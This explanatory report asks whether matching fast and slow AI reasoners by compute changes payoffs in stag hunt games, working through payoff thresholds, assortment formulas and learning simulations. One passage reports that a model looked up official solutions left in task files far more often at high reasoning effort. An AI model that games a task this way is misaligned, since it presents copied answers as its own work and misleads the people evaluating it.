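# Does pairing fast and slow AI reasoners hurt coordination? Matching by compute in stag hunt games

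## The stag hunt, and what makes an AI reasoner fast or slow

The stag hunt is a two-player game from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each player picks between a joint action, which brings a large reward only if the partner also picks it, and a solo action, which brings a smaller but guaranteed reward. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a party of deer hunters succeeds only if each man keeps to his post, and any of them may run off after a passing hare. Philosophers and economists use the game to model trust between people who all prefer the same outcome. Researchers now also test language models with it, because companies have begun deploying them as agents that buy, negotiate and work alongside other agents.

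AI agents differ in how long they reason before they act. Some answer at once, while others first write out pages of intermediate reasoning. Someone building a multi-agent system can group agents of similar speed or mix fast and slow ones. Whether mixing hurts coordination depends on the game's payoffs and on how extra reasoning affects an agent's choice.

### The payoffs and the two-thirds threshold

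The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff of the player whose choices label the rows, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) used exactly these payoffs in a battery of 38 games given to 25 language models.

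Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. If both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare falls from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag falls from 2 to 0. The best choice therefore depends on what the partner is likely to do.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 4*p* on average, and hunting hare earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3. The two payoffs are close near that point. At *p* = 0.6, stag earns 2.4 and hare earns 2.6, while at *p* = 0.7, stag earns 2.8 and hare earns 2.7.

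The outcome in which both players hunt stag is *payoff-dominant*, meaning that both do better there than in the other equilibrium. The outcome in which both hunt hare is *risk-dominant*, meaning that hare is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the partner will do. If the partner is equally likely to hunt either, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 2.5. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) describes a player who reasons this way as cautious, and not necessarily a pessimist. The risk can also be measured by the *basin of attraction* of stag, the share of possible beliefs about the partner that justify hunting it. Here the basin is one third, because stag is the better choice only when the probability that the partner hunts stag is above 2/3. Small changes to the payoffs move this threshold. Affonso also ran a riskier version, with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 3 in place of 4, 0, 3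 and 2, which raises it to 3/4. In *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game*, Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues (2019) gave students in Rome four stag hunts with thresholds from 5/8 to 7/8.

In the table, a hare is worth 3 if the partner hunts stag and 2 if both players hunt hare, whereas in the simplest version of the story it is worth the same either way. Skyrms allows for this difference because two hare hunters compete, and he still counts the game as a stag hunt as long as the effect is small. But the difference matters once players can talk, because a player who intends to hunt hare gains if the partner hunts stag, and so has a reason to promise stag falsely.

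### The prisoner's dilemma, and games where partners must differ

Much of the evidence about fast and slow reasoners comes from other games, most often the prisoner's dilemma. Changing one payoff for both players turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag got 5 instead of 3. Hunting hare would then be better whatever the partner did, earning 5 rather than 4 against a stag hunter and 2 rather than 0 against a hare hunter. Both players would hunt hare and get 2 each, although they could get 4 each if both hunted stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag action is called "cooperate" and the hare action "defect".

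In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about the payoffs can work out that defecting is better whatever the partner does, but in a stag hunt the same player's best choice depends on what the partner is likely to do. So if longer reasoning makes an agent defect more in the prisoner's dilemma, it doesn't follow that the agent will choose hare more often in a stag hunt.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. In an example from Skyrms, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. Over the whole run, two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors 5 each. When the types meet, the defector can expect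 7 and the cooperator 4. With these payoffs the game is a stag hunt, and conditional cooperation is the better choice only if the partner is a conditional cooperator with probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the table. Evidence from repeated prisoner's dilemmas is therefore more relevant to the stag hunt than evidence from single rounds.

Some games reward partners for choosing differently. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents repeatedly choose between two options. Each agent got 5 points if the choices differed and nothing if they matched. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face a similar problem, because they still crash if they swerve to the same side. Two identical agents that always give the same answer to the same question would score zero in every round of this game, but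 they would never miscoordinate in a stag hunt, though they might well settle on hare. A finding that similar reasoners coordinate badly in this game may therefore reverse in the stag hunt.

### Fast and slow reasoners

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation. *Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses to produce an answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A *fast reasoner* is an AI system that answers with little or no intermediate reasoning, while a *slow reasoner* generates extended reasoning before it answers.

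The labels "fast" and "slow" have no settled meaning for machines. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) classes every model that writes token by token as slow and calls a system fast only if it returns a decision in one or a few passes, as a classifier does. By that definition, nearly every language model that has played a stag hunt was slow, whether its thinking was on or off.

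The cleanest comparison uses one model and switches its thinking on and off, or varies its reasoning effort. Many current models have an effort setting, which typically runs from "none" to "max". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this setting adjusts the computation at test time and leaves the underlying model unchanged. The comparison is still imperfect because, according to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models (*Adaptive thinking*), a special system prompt is added automatically whenever thinking is active. The two conditions therefore differ in their instructions as well as their compute.

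Users can no longer turn off thinking in some of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Effort* lists it as always on for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, while users can still disable it in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. With the larger two, an experimenter can only compare lower effort with higher, and Anthropic describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At medium effort, a Claude model may skip thinking on a simple query. A stag hunt takes only a few lines to describe, so an agent labeled as slower could answer immediately. Experimenters can check for this using the count of reasoning tokens that Anthropic's interface returns with every response.

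A token budget gives finer control, but a budget of zero can give different results from switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images and video, had each model write one stretch of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens, then cut that same stretch at different points to test smaller budgets. For several models, including Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower at a budget of zero than with thinking switched off, although neither setting produces any reasoning. The two settings used different prompts, and the zero-budget prompt was set up for thinking but left the thought empty.

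More compute can also change how a model works on a task. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol a set of programming tasks whose files happened to contain the official solutions. The model looked up the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the "xhigh" setting. On a different benchmark, it solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved at high, though each task ran only once per setting and some of those reversals are probably noise. A slow reasoner may therefore approach a stag hunt differently from a fast one, which is a reason to test its choices rather than assume they are the fast reasoner's choices with fewer mistakes. When a task has many steps, a lower effort setting can also use more total compute. On terminal tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning set to none and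 5.4 at low effort. This problem doesn't arise when the whole task is one choice between stag and hare.

Other studies compare two different models, one built to reason at length and one not, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Their training differs too, which can change how willing they are to cooperate as well as how long they reason, so we can't tell whether compute or training caused a gap between them. Affonso found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's reasoning capability did. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. Across all 25 models, the rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If a researcher paired a fast reasoner from one company with a slow one from another, the result could depend mostly on which companies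 they chose.

### Intuition and deliberation

The idea that speed of thought might affect cooperation comes from psychology. In the dual-process model, as Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2023) summarise it in *Assortativity in cognition*, human decisions come from an interplay of intuition, which is fast and automatic, and deliberation, which is slow and takes effort. Intuition relies on habits that have worked in daily life, and deliberation looks at the case at hand. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, sets out a precise version in which people using intuition play an equilibrium of the familiar situation that the game resembles, and people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the game itself. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma these equilibria can differ, because daily life consists largely of repeated dealings in which cooperation is rewarded. The theory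 only partly predicts behaviour in the stag hunt. Belloc and colleagues point out that the game has no dominant action, so deliberation alone can't settle on stag or hare, and what intuition favours depends on which habit prevails in the player's society. A language model with its thinking switched off is at best a loose analogue of a person acting on habit.

### Three questions about pairing

Asking whether it hurts to pair fast and slow reasoners runs together three questions that need different experiments.

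To test whether thinking longer changes an agent's choice, a researcher gives one model the same stag hunt at two compute settings and compares how often it hunts stag. If agents play once, choose independently and know nothing about each other, matching them by compute can change the average payoff only if these two rates differ.

Mixing hurts coordination if a mixed pair does worse than the average of the two matched pairs, even if it does better than the slow pair. Suppose, for illustration, that fast reasoners hunt stag 90% of the time and slow reasoners 50%. With the payoffs in the table, two fast reasoners average 3.53 points each, two slow ones average 2.25, and a mixed pair averages 2.65. The mixed pair does better than the slow pair, but two fast and two slow reasoners would average 2.89 if sorted into matched pairs. The fast reasoner bears the loss from mixing, since its score drops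 from 3.53 to 2.05 while the slow reasoner's rises from 2.25 to 3.25. If the two stag-hunting rates were reversed, the slow reasoner would bear the loss instead, and the averages for mixed and sorted pairs would stay the same.

A direct test would run fast-fast, slow-slow and mixed pairs in a stag hunt, using copies of one model at two compute settings. Few studies come close to this. Affonso had 16 models play one another and themselves, five times per pairing in each game, and two of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, took part both with and without thinking. But the study's coordination score is the share of rounds in which the two choices match, so a pair that always hunts hare scores as high as a pair that always hunts stag.

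Pairing can change what agents learn. An agent that hunts stag among hare hunters gets 0 each time and, if it learns from its rewards, will soon switch to hare. Among stag hunters it gets 4 and keeps hunting stag. It can then carry the habit it learned to every later partner. Bilancini and colleagues simulated agents that remembered what cooperating and defecting had earned them and relied on that memory whenever they acted on intuition. When intuitive agents met each other more often, and deliberating agents also met each other more often, intuitive play became more cooperative, while deliberating agents behaved as before. The agents played one-off and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so the result may not apply to the table above. It also doesn't apply to every AI agent. A language model that has finished training learns nothing from one game to the next unless its prompt includes a record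 of earlier play, but an agent still in training can pick up a lasting habit from the partners its developers give it.

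## When sorting partners raises the average payoff

Hunting stag yields a higher average payoff when stag hunters mostly meet other stag hunters. Biologists and economists can calculate how much sorting it takes for hunting stag to yield more than hunting hare. Their result concerns sorting agents by whether they hunt stag or hare. A developer who groups AI agents by compute sorts them by how long they think. That helps only if thinking time predicts who hunts stag, and it helps less than sorting by action unless the prediction is perfect.

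### Sorting agents by what they do

The usual measure of sorting is the assortment index. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, defines it as the share of cooperators among the partners of cooperators, minus the share of cooperators among the partners of defectors. If 70% of stag hunters' partners hunt stag, and 40% of hare hunters' partners do, the index is 0.3. Bergstrom developed the measure in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which describes agents "hardwired" to cooperate or defect. Each agent in these models takes a fixed action without reasoning, and types that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation.

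Call the index for actions *r*, and let *x* be the share of stag hunters in the population. One can picture the pairing as a lottery in which an agent gets a partner of its own type with probability *r*, and otherwise a partner drawn at random from everyone. Under the payoffs used so far, a stag hunter earns 4 from its own type and 4*x* on average from a random partner. A hare hunter earns 2 from its own type and 2 + *x* from a random partner. The averages are therefore 4*r* + 4*x*(1 − *r*) for stag and 2 + *x*(1 − *r*) for hare, and stag earns more when

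*x* > (2 − 4*r*) / (3(1 − *r*)).

With random pairing (*r* = 0), this gives a threshold of 2/3. The threshold falls to 1/2 at *r* = 0.2 and to 2/9 at *r* = 0.4. At *r* = 1/2 and above, it disappears and even rare stag hunters spread, because they meet each other at least half the time and so average at least 2, which is what hare hunters get from each other.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Assortative Interactions* (Iyer and Killingback, 2020) derives the general equation for any game with two players and two actions. In its stag hunt, about two people rowing one boat, the assortment index at which rare cooperators spread rises from 1/3 to 2/3 as rowing takes more effort. In Affonso's riskier stag hunt, it is 3/5.

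An index of 1/2 is high. Bergstrom shows that it is the index for full siblings if each child copies one parent at random and the parents didn't choose each other by type. First cousins have an index of 1/8, which would lower the stag threshold only to 4/7. Bergstrom also uses a "semi-Kantian" rule to predict which action such a process favours. It is the action that would be best if the partner copied it with probability *r* and otherwise behaved like a random member of the population.

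Stag hunters need assortment only for a while. Skyrms (2007) points out in *Evolution and the Social Contract* that once everybody hunts stag, the sorting can fade, because nobody gains by switching to hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, defectors would take over as soon as it faded. If the table's 3 became a 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators would permanently need an index above 1/3.

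Skyrms describes several ways in which stag hunters could get started among hare hunters. One is a "secret handshake", in which a newcomer sends a signal, hunts stag with anyone who sends the same signal, and hunts hare with everyone else. The newcomer earns as much as the hare hunters when it meets one of them, and more when it meets its own kind. Another is a grid on which agents play with their neighbours but can see the results of agents further away. Hare hunters at the edge of a cluster then see how well the stag hunters in the middle do, and copy them. Skyrms notes that stag hunting can fail even when agents play with their neighbours. In models by the economist Glenn Ellison, where joint hare is risk-dominant, hare hunters invade and quickly take over.

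Assortment can also make outcomes worse. If every agent always met the other type, a stag hunter would get 0 and a hare hunter 3. Bruner (2026) argues in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* that more positive assortment can sometimes stabilise inefficient outcomes that were unattainable with less. That can't happen in the simple two-type model above, where joint hare is already stable without sorting and a higher *r* only makes it easier to leave.

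This assumes that someone can tell stag hunters from hare hunters before they play. Bergstrom also studies agents who carry imperfect labels and pair up with others who have the same label. The index then depends on how common cooperators are, and approaches zero when they are very rare or nearly universal. If the labels are right 80% of the time, the definition above gives an index of 0.36 when half the population hunts stag, 0.17 when a tenth does and 0.02 when one in a hundred does. In the table's stag hunt, these labels would lower the threshold from 2/3 to 1/3, but stag hunters still couldn't spread if they started out very rare.

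The effect of sorting also depends on what agents know about themselves. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, supposes that a cooperator labelled as a defector knows the label is wrong and refuses to pair with others labelled as defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bergstrom's labels can lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, but with this self-knowledge the population ends up all of one type. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* studies matching that groups cooperators together, and it also treats imperfect information as a threat to such matching.

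### Sorting agents by how long they think

Compute is an imperfect label for how an agent will play. A slow reasoner may hunt stag more or less often than a fast one, but its thinking time doesn't determine its choice. The incentives also differ. A hare hunter that switches to stag gets better partners under assortment by action, but keeps the same partners under assortment by compute because it still thinks for just as long.

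How much sorting by compute can achieve follows from a short piece of algebra, which is this report's own calculation and not a published result. Suppose that slow reasoners make up a share *f* of the population, and that the stag-hunting rates of slow and fast reasoners are fixed and differ by *D*. Let *a* be the payoff when both hunt stag and *d* the payoff when both hunt hare. In a mismatch, the stag hunter gets *b* and the hare hunter gets *c*. If two partners hunt stag with probabilities *p* and *q*, and choose independently, their average payoff is

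*d* + ((*b* + *c*)/2 − *d*)(*p* + *q*) + (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)*pq*.

Pairing the same agents differently can't change the average of *p* + *q*, because every agent keeps its own rate. It can change the average of *pq*. With random pairing, that average is the square of the population's mean stag rate. With an assortment index of *A* for compute, it is higher by *A* times the variance of the stag rates, and the variance is *f*(1 − *f*)*D*². Compared with random pairing, sorting therefore raises the mean payoff per player by

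*A* × (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*) × *f*(1 − *f*) × *D*².

In a made-up example, half the agents hunt stag 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The averages are the same whichever half is slow. The bracket is 4 − 0 − 3 + 2 = 3, so full sorting gains 3 × 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.27 points per player.

| Partners | Agent with stag rate 0.9 | Agent with stag rate 0.3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same type | 3.53 | 1.97 | 2.75 |
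| Random | 2.42 | 2.54 | 2.48 |
| Always the other type | 1.31 | 3.11 | 2.21 |

Moving from random pairing to full sorting raises the average payoff, but the frequent stag hunters gain 1.11 points while the others lose 0.57. In a mixed pair, the frequent stag hunter gets 1.31, less than the 2 it could be sure of by always hunting hare, and its partner gets 3.11. Whether a developer should sort these agents depends on whether one owner collects all the payoffs. If the agents work for different people, the half whose agents lose points would object.

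Sorting can also change which type scores higher. With random partners, the agents that rarely hunt stag score slightly higher, 2.54 against 2.42. A company that tested agents this way and kept only the higher-scoring type would end up with a population that averages 1.97. When the index is above about 0.07, the frequent stag hunters score higher. So a benchmark that pairs agents at random could favour a different compute setting from one that pairs each agent with copies of itself, even though each agent behaves the same way in both.

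Because the formula squares *D*, sorting gains little when the two groups behave similarly. If their stag rates were 10 percentage points apart, full sorting would gain less than 0.01 points per player. With a gap of two percentage points, like the one between the thinking and non-thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Affonso's cooperation games, it would gain 0.0003 points. The gain also shrinks when the groups differ in size. With the original rates of 0.9 and 0.3, it falls from 0.27 to 0.10 if only one reasoner in ten is slow.

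Changing what the agents do would usually raise the average payoff more than changing whom they meet. If the agents with a stag rate of 0.3 could be brought up to 0.9, every agent would average 3.53 under any pairing. That is 1.05 more than the average under random pairing in the original population, and about four times the gain from full sorting.

Even if *A* is 1, so that no fast reasoner meets a slow one, the index for actions, *r*, is only 0.375 in the example, because an agent that hunts stag has a 75% chance of a stag-hunting partner and one that hunts hare has a 37.5% chance. If the two groups hunted stag at rates of 0.65 and 0.55 instead, complete sorting by compute would give an *r* of about 0.01.

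Sorting agents by compute setting may not sort them by how much they think. Bilancini and colleagues prove that sorting people by type sorts them by intuition and deliberation only if the types differ in how often they deliberate. The same holds for AI agents whose effort setting only makes thinking more likely. Suppose agents at a high setting think before 90% of their choices, and an equal number at a medium setting think before 50%. Sorting them fully by setting would give an index of only 0.19 for actual thinking. The index for actions would be even lower unless thinking completely determined the choice.

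Bilancini and colleagues show that partners can also end up thinking alike without being sorted, if features of the task, such as its complexity, affect how likely an agent is to deliberate. Both partners face the same task, so both tend to deliberate when it is hard and neither tends to when it is easy. To isolate the effect of pairing by compute, an experimenter therefore has to keep the task the same across pairs.

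The formula assumes that partners choose independently, but two copies of one model given the same prompt may not. If copies hunt stag 30% of the time and always match each other's choice, they average 2.60 instead of 1.97 because they never mismatch. A researcher who compared pairs of copies with pairs of different models could mistake this gain for an effect of matched compute.

### Which games reward sorting

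Sorting raises the average payoff only if the bracket, *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*, is positive. The bracket equals (*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*). The first term is what a player loses by switching to hare when the partner hunts stag, and the second is what a player loses by switching to stag when the partner hunts hare. Both are positive by definition in a stag hunt. So sorting by compute cannot lower the average payoff, whichever type hunts stag more, as long as behaviour stays fixed and partners choose independently.

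The effect of sorting differs in other games. The last column of the next table gives the change in average payoff from full sorting, again with half the agents choosing the first action at a rate of 0.9 and half at 0.3.

| Game | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Bracket | Change from full sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt used here | 4, 0, 3, 2 | 3 | +0.27 |
| Affonso's riskier stag hunt | 5, 0, 4, 3 | 4 | +0.36 |
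| Prisoner's dilemma made by raising *c* to 5 | 4, 0, 5, 2 | 1 | +0.09 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in Skyrms | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Another common prisoner's dilemma | 3, 0, 5, 1 | −1 | −0.09 |
| Game where partners must differ | 0, 5, 5, 0 | −10 | −0.90 |

The bracket is zero in the standard prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by a fixed amount and raises the partner's by a fixed amount. Sobkowicz calls such games additive. Each cooperative act adds the same amount to the total no matter who the partner is, so if behaviour is fixed, the choice of partners affects only who gets the benefit. We therefore couldn't infer anything about the stag hunt from a null result in an additive prisoner's dilemma. Where partners must differ, as in the game that Mu and colleagues gave to language models, sorting lowers the average payoff.

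The economist Gary Becker found the same condition in *A Theory of Marriage* (1974), where he asks which men and women will marry if they differ in some trait and each household produces a joint output. If raising the trait in both partners adds more than the two separate increases would, pairing like with like gives the largest total. If it adds less, pairing unlike partners does. If it adds the same, every arrangement gives the same total. In the stag hunt, the trait is the stag-hunting rate and the joint output is the partners' combined payoff. Raising both rates adds more than the two separate increases would exactly when the bracket is positive.

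One of Becker's examples shows why judging an arrangement by a single pair is misleading. Suppose there are two men and two women. The first man would produce 8 with the first woman and 4 with the second, while the second man would produce 9 with the first woman and 7 with the second. Forming the most productive couple, which makes 9, leaves a couple that makes 4, for a total of 13. The other arrangement makes 15. Similarly, in the stag hunt example, a mixed pair outscores two infrequent stag hunters by 2.21 to 1.97, but mixing lowers the overall average.

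### When agents influence the sorting themselves

So far, agents have been assigned partners, but agents that choose their own might sort themselves. Skyrms observes that in a stag hunt cooperators want to meet each other, while noncooperators "do not much care". That is true of the simplest stag hunt, but with the payoffs used here, hare hunters would also prefer to be paired with stag hunters.

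In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, both types prefer a partner that hunts stag often. If a pair forms only when both agree, the frequent stag hunters will choose each other and leave the rest to pair among themselves. Even if partners could divide their output as they liked, as Becker's model allows, an infrequent stag hunter couldn't offer a frequent one enough to pair with it. The infrequent stag hunter would gain 1.14 points by moving from a partner of its own type to a frequent stag hunter, but the frequent stag hunter would lose 2.22 by accepting. This assumes that agents can recognise a partner's stag rate. If they see only its compute setting, they first have to find out which setting goes with hunting stag.

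Nax and Rigos (2015), in *Assortativity evolving from social dilemmas*, model a population that votes on how much to sort partners by action. An agent that has done well with a partner who chose the same action tends to vote for more sorting, and one that has done well in a mixed pair tends to vote for less. The level of sorting shifts with the vote while the action with the higher payoff becomes more common. In nearly every game they consider, the only stable results are full sorting and no sorting. They attribute this to the model having no cost of sorting, and suggest that costs could explain the intermediate levels seen in real populations.

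None of their games is a stag hunt, since defecting is always the best reply to a cooperator. Their results still show how misleading it can be to assume that behaviour is fixed. In one of their games, two cooperators get 0.55 each and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0.40 and the defector gets 1. With random pairing, the population settles at 47% cooperators and an average payoff of 0.47. Sorting the agents by action, without letting them change, would cut the average to 0.26, because the bracket is negative. But once sorted, cooperators earn 0.55 and defectors earn nothing, so cooperation spreads until everyone cooperates and the average reaches 0.55.

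Changes in behaviour can also cancel a gain from sorting. In one set of simulations, Bilancini and colleagues had pairs of agents play two versions of a game. Both agents did best by choosing the same action, but the best action differed between versions. Sorting agents by intuition and deliberation helped directly, because deliberating agents met each other more often and coordinated easily. But it also left intuitive agents with fewer deliberating partners to learn from. When one version was much more common than the other, the harm to intuitive agents' learning outweighed the direct benefit, and the average payoff fell.

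## Simulations in which agents think at different depths and learn from rewards

The sorting formula treats each agent's stag-hunting rate as fixed. In simulations of learning and evolution, agents change their behavior in response to what they or others earn, so one partner can affect how an agent treats later partners. None of the simulated agents is a language model, and few of the games are true stag hunts.

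### Agents that switch between intuition and deliberation

Bilancini and colleagues simulated 500 agents over 5,000 periods. In each period the agents met in pairs and each chose to cooperate or defect. A pair played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with probability *p* and a one-shot version with probability 1 − *p*. In the repeated game, each agent chose only once, between always defecting and playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The payoffs for that choice were averages over an infinite series of rounds.

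| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | One cooperates, one defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 4 each | 1 each | Cooperator 0, defector 5 |
| Repeated | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The repeated game is a stag hunt in which cooperating carries no risk, because an agent gets 1 if it defects and at least 1 if it cooperates, whatever its partner does. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if there is any chance that the partner will cooperate, whereas in the stag hunt used so far that chance has to exceed 2/3. Deliberating agents in this model never have to judge whether their partner is reliable enough, which is the main difficulty of a stag hunt.

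Every agent acts on intuition with the same probability *K* and deliberates otherwise, so the same agent is sometimes a fast reasoner and sometimes a slow one. When it deliberates, it recognises the game and chooses the best reply, which is to defect in the one-shot game and cooperate in the repeated one. On intuition it can't tell the games apart, so it takes the action whose remembered reward is higher, or chooses at random if the two are equal.

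The assortment index *A* is the probability that a single random draw decides how both partners think. Otherwise, each partner gets its own draw. The share of mixed pairs is therefore 2*K*(1 − *K*)(1 − *A*). If agents act on intuition half the time, half of the pairs are mixed when *A* is 0, a quarter when it is 0.5, and none when it is 1.

An agent's memory consists of two numbers, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After each game it updates the number for the action it has just taken:

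new *R* = (1 − *α*) × old *R* + *α* × reward.

The learning rate *α*, the weight on the latest reward, was 0.5 in the main simulations. Agents update after deliberate choices too, so those choices shape their later intuition.

### How partners change an agent's habit

Suppose an agent remembers a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it cooperates when it acts on intuition. If the game is one-shot and its partner deliberates, the partner defects and the agent gets 0. Its remembered reward for cooperating drops from 3 to 1.5, which is below 2, so it defects the next time it acts on intuition.

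Its memory of cooperating now stays at 1.5 until it cooperates again. It can do so on intuition if defecting keeps earning only 1, because two such rewards lower its memory of defecting from 2 to 1.25. Deliberation can make it cooperate sooner. Suppose it next deliberates in a repeated game, cooperates, and earns 4. Its memory of cooperating rises to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.75. Its memory of defecting is still 2, so it will now cooperate on intuition again.

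Mixed pairs also affect the deliberating partner, as its rewards show.

| Partner of a deliberating agent | One-shot game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Also deliberates | Defects and earns 1 | Cooperates and earns 4 |
| Cooperates on intuition | Defects and earns 5 | Cooperates and earns 4 |
| Defects on intuition | Defects and earns 1 | Cooperates and earns 1 |

Defecting against an intuitive cooperator earns 5, which would raise an agent's remembered reward for defecting from 2 to 3.5. Defecting against another deliberating agent earns only 1, which would lower the same remembered reward to 1.5. In a one-shot game, both partners in a mixed pair can therefore learn to defect, since one gets 0 for cooperating and the other gets 5 for defecting. Two deliberating agents always earn 4 when they cooperate and 1 when they defect, so both develop a more cooperative intuition.

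Sorting also makes it easier to recover from a habit of defecting. Suppose agents act on intuition 80% of the time and currently always defect when they do. An agent that deliberates and cooperates in a repeated game earns 4 only if its partner is deliberating too. The chance of that is 20% when *A* is 0, 60% when *A* is 0.5, and 100% when *A* is 1.

In the simulations, cooperation rose steadily with *A*. Deliberating agents cooperated at a constant rate, equal to *p*, so all of the increase came from intuitive choices. Sorting had little effect when repeated games were common, because intuition was already cooperative. It also had little effect when agents deliberated often, because deliberating agents then met each other anyway. When repeated games and deliberation were both rare, intuitive choices were often less cooperative than deliberate ones at low *A* and more cooperative at high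 *A*. Other payoffs and learning rates gave similar results.

More deliberation also made intuition more cooperative, but it didn't always raise the average payoff, which was often highest at a *K* between 0 and 1. If half the games are one-shot and everyone always deliberates, agents earn 4 in half their games and 1 in the other half, for an average of 2.5, whereas agents who cooperated out of habit in every game would average 4.

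These results rely on agents that switch between the two ways of thinking. An agent that always acted on intuition, like a model with its thinking permanently off, would keep defecting with any partner once its remembered payoff from cooperating fell below 1, because defecting never earns less than 1. Three payoffs of 0 in a row are enough to lower that memory from 4 to 0.5. Sorting could protect a group of intuitive agents that all cooperated from the start, because none of them would ever earn 0, but it couldn't restore cooperation once they had lost it. To recover, they would need some random exploration, which most practical learning algorithms include but the intuitive agents in this model lack.

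Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, treat fast and slow agents as separate types, but the agents forage for food and have no partners to coordinate with. Fast agents get to food more often but eat it all at once, while slow agents ration it. Depending on how plentiful food is and how much of an advantage speed gives, one type takes over, the two coexist, or the type that starts out common wins. If the mix of types also changes the environment after a long enough delay, their shares can rise and fall in cycles. So slower, more careful thinking may not win out even when there is no coordination problem.

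### Two cases in which sorting can lower payoffs

To test how general the benefit of sorting was, Bilancini and colleagues replaced the original pair of games. In one variant, described earlier, sorting lowered the average payoff if one version of the game was much more common than the other. Both versions were the riskless repeated game, with actions F and S. In one version, each partner gets 4 if both choose F, and in the other, each gets 4 if both choose S. Otherwise, each gets 1. Deliberating agents recognise the version and choose correctly, while intuitive agents can only follow a habit.

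Suppose the version in which F is right comes up 90% of the time. An intuitive agent's average reward then depends on its partner as follows.

| Partner | Agent chooses F | Agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberates | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Chooses F on intuition | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Chooses S on intuition | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Two intuitive agents that habitually choose S can stay stuck there, because neither would gain by switching alone. A deliberating partner chooses F whenever F is right, so an intuitive agent that tries F with such a partner will usually earn 4 and remember it, but sorting takes these partners away from intuitive agents.

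The direct gain from pairing deliberating agents with each other can be small. If half of all choices are intuitive and every intuitive choice is F, full sorting raises the average payoff from 3.775 to 3.85. But this gain would disappear if sorting also lowered the share of intuitive choices that are F to below about 97%.

Agents in the other variant played two one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, again with the actions swapped. Here deliberation makes agents defect, and the total payoff is higher when they mistake one game for the other. Suppose F is the selfish action in the more common game. Agents with a habit of choosing F will sometimes meet a deliberating partner in the rarer game, where S is the selfish action. The partner earns 5 from S while the intuitive agent gets 0 from F, and both become more inclined to choose S. This makes them more cooperative in the common game, where S is the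 cooperative action. Sorting prevents such encounters, and it lowered payoffs when agents relied mostly on intuition. It raised payoffs when they deliberated often, because the encounters it prevented then mostly made agents more inclined to choose F.

Both variants use the same rules for thinking, memory and pairing as the original model. Whether sorting helps depends on what the agents would have learned from mixed pairs, and the assortment index alone isn't enough to determine that.

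### When deliberation has a cost

The original pair of games comes from Bear and Rand (2016), whose agents give up some of their payoff to deliberate. The amount varies at random from one decision to the next, and each agent has a limit on how much it will give up. Strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation, but agents don't learn from their own rewards. Bear and Rand found that evolution favours only two strategies. One always defects and never deliberates. The other cooperates on intuition, and sometimes deliberates so that it can defect when the game is one-shot.

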